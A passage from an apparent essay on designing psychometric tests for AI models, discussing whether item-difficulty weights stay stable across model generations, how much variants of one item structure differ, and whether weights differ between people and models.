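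Weights that shifted with each generation of models would be just as damaging in practice, because the research needed to estimate them is worthwhile only if they stay valid long enough to produce many items. People's minds change slowly, but developers release new models every few months. In *CogniLoad*, raising the complexity from 3 to 10 hurt o3's performance as much as making the puzzle 2.3 times longer. For GPT-5, which came out less than four months later, it was equivalent to making the puzzle 3.4 times longer. This compares only two models, and the estimates are uncertain. A general rise in ability would not be a problem, because models would solve harder items without any change in the items' order of difficulty.

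The method would also fail if items from the same structure differed widely in difficulty. Embretson's items did not differ widely for people. But Kelly and colleagues found that when a leading model failed one version of a simple question, it usually passed the other three, so details that a designer considers irrelevant may affect whether a model answers correctly. With ten items per structure, the trial could measure this variation directly. If a particular shape or shade caused the failures, the designer could add it to the features or remove it from the generator. If the failures followed no pattern, the designer could not predict the difficulty of single items, but might still be able to predict averages over many items.

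If the weights differed for people and models, the designer could still build a good test for AI systems, but equal scores would no longer suggest that a person and a model had coped with the same demands. The comparison might even get worse as models improve. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites a 2024 study by He-Yueya and colleagues in which smaller models sometimes matched people's results more closely than larger ones did.
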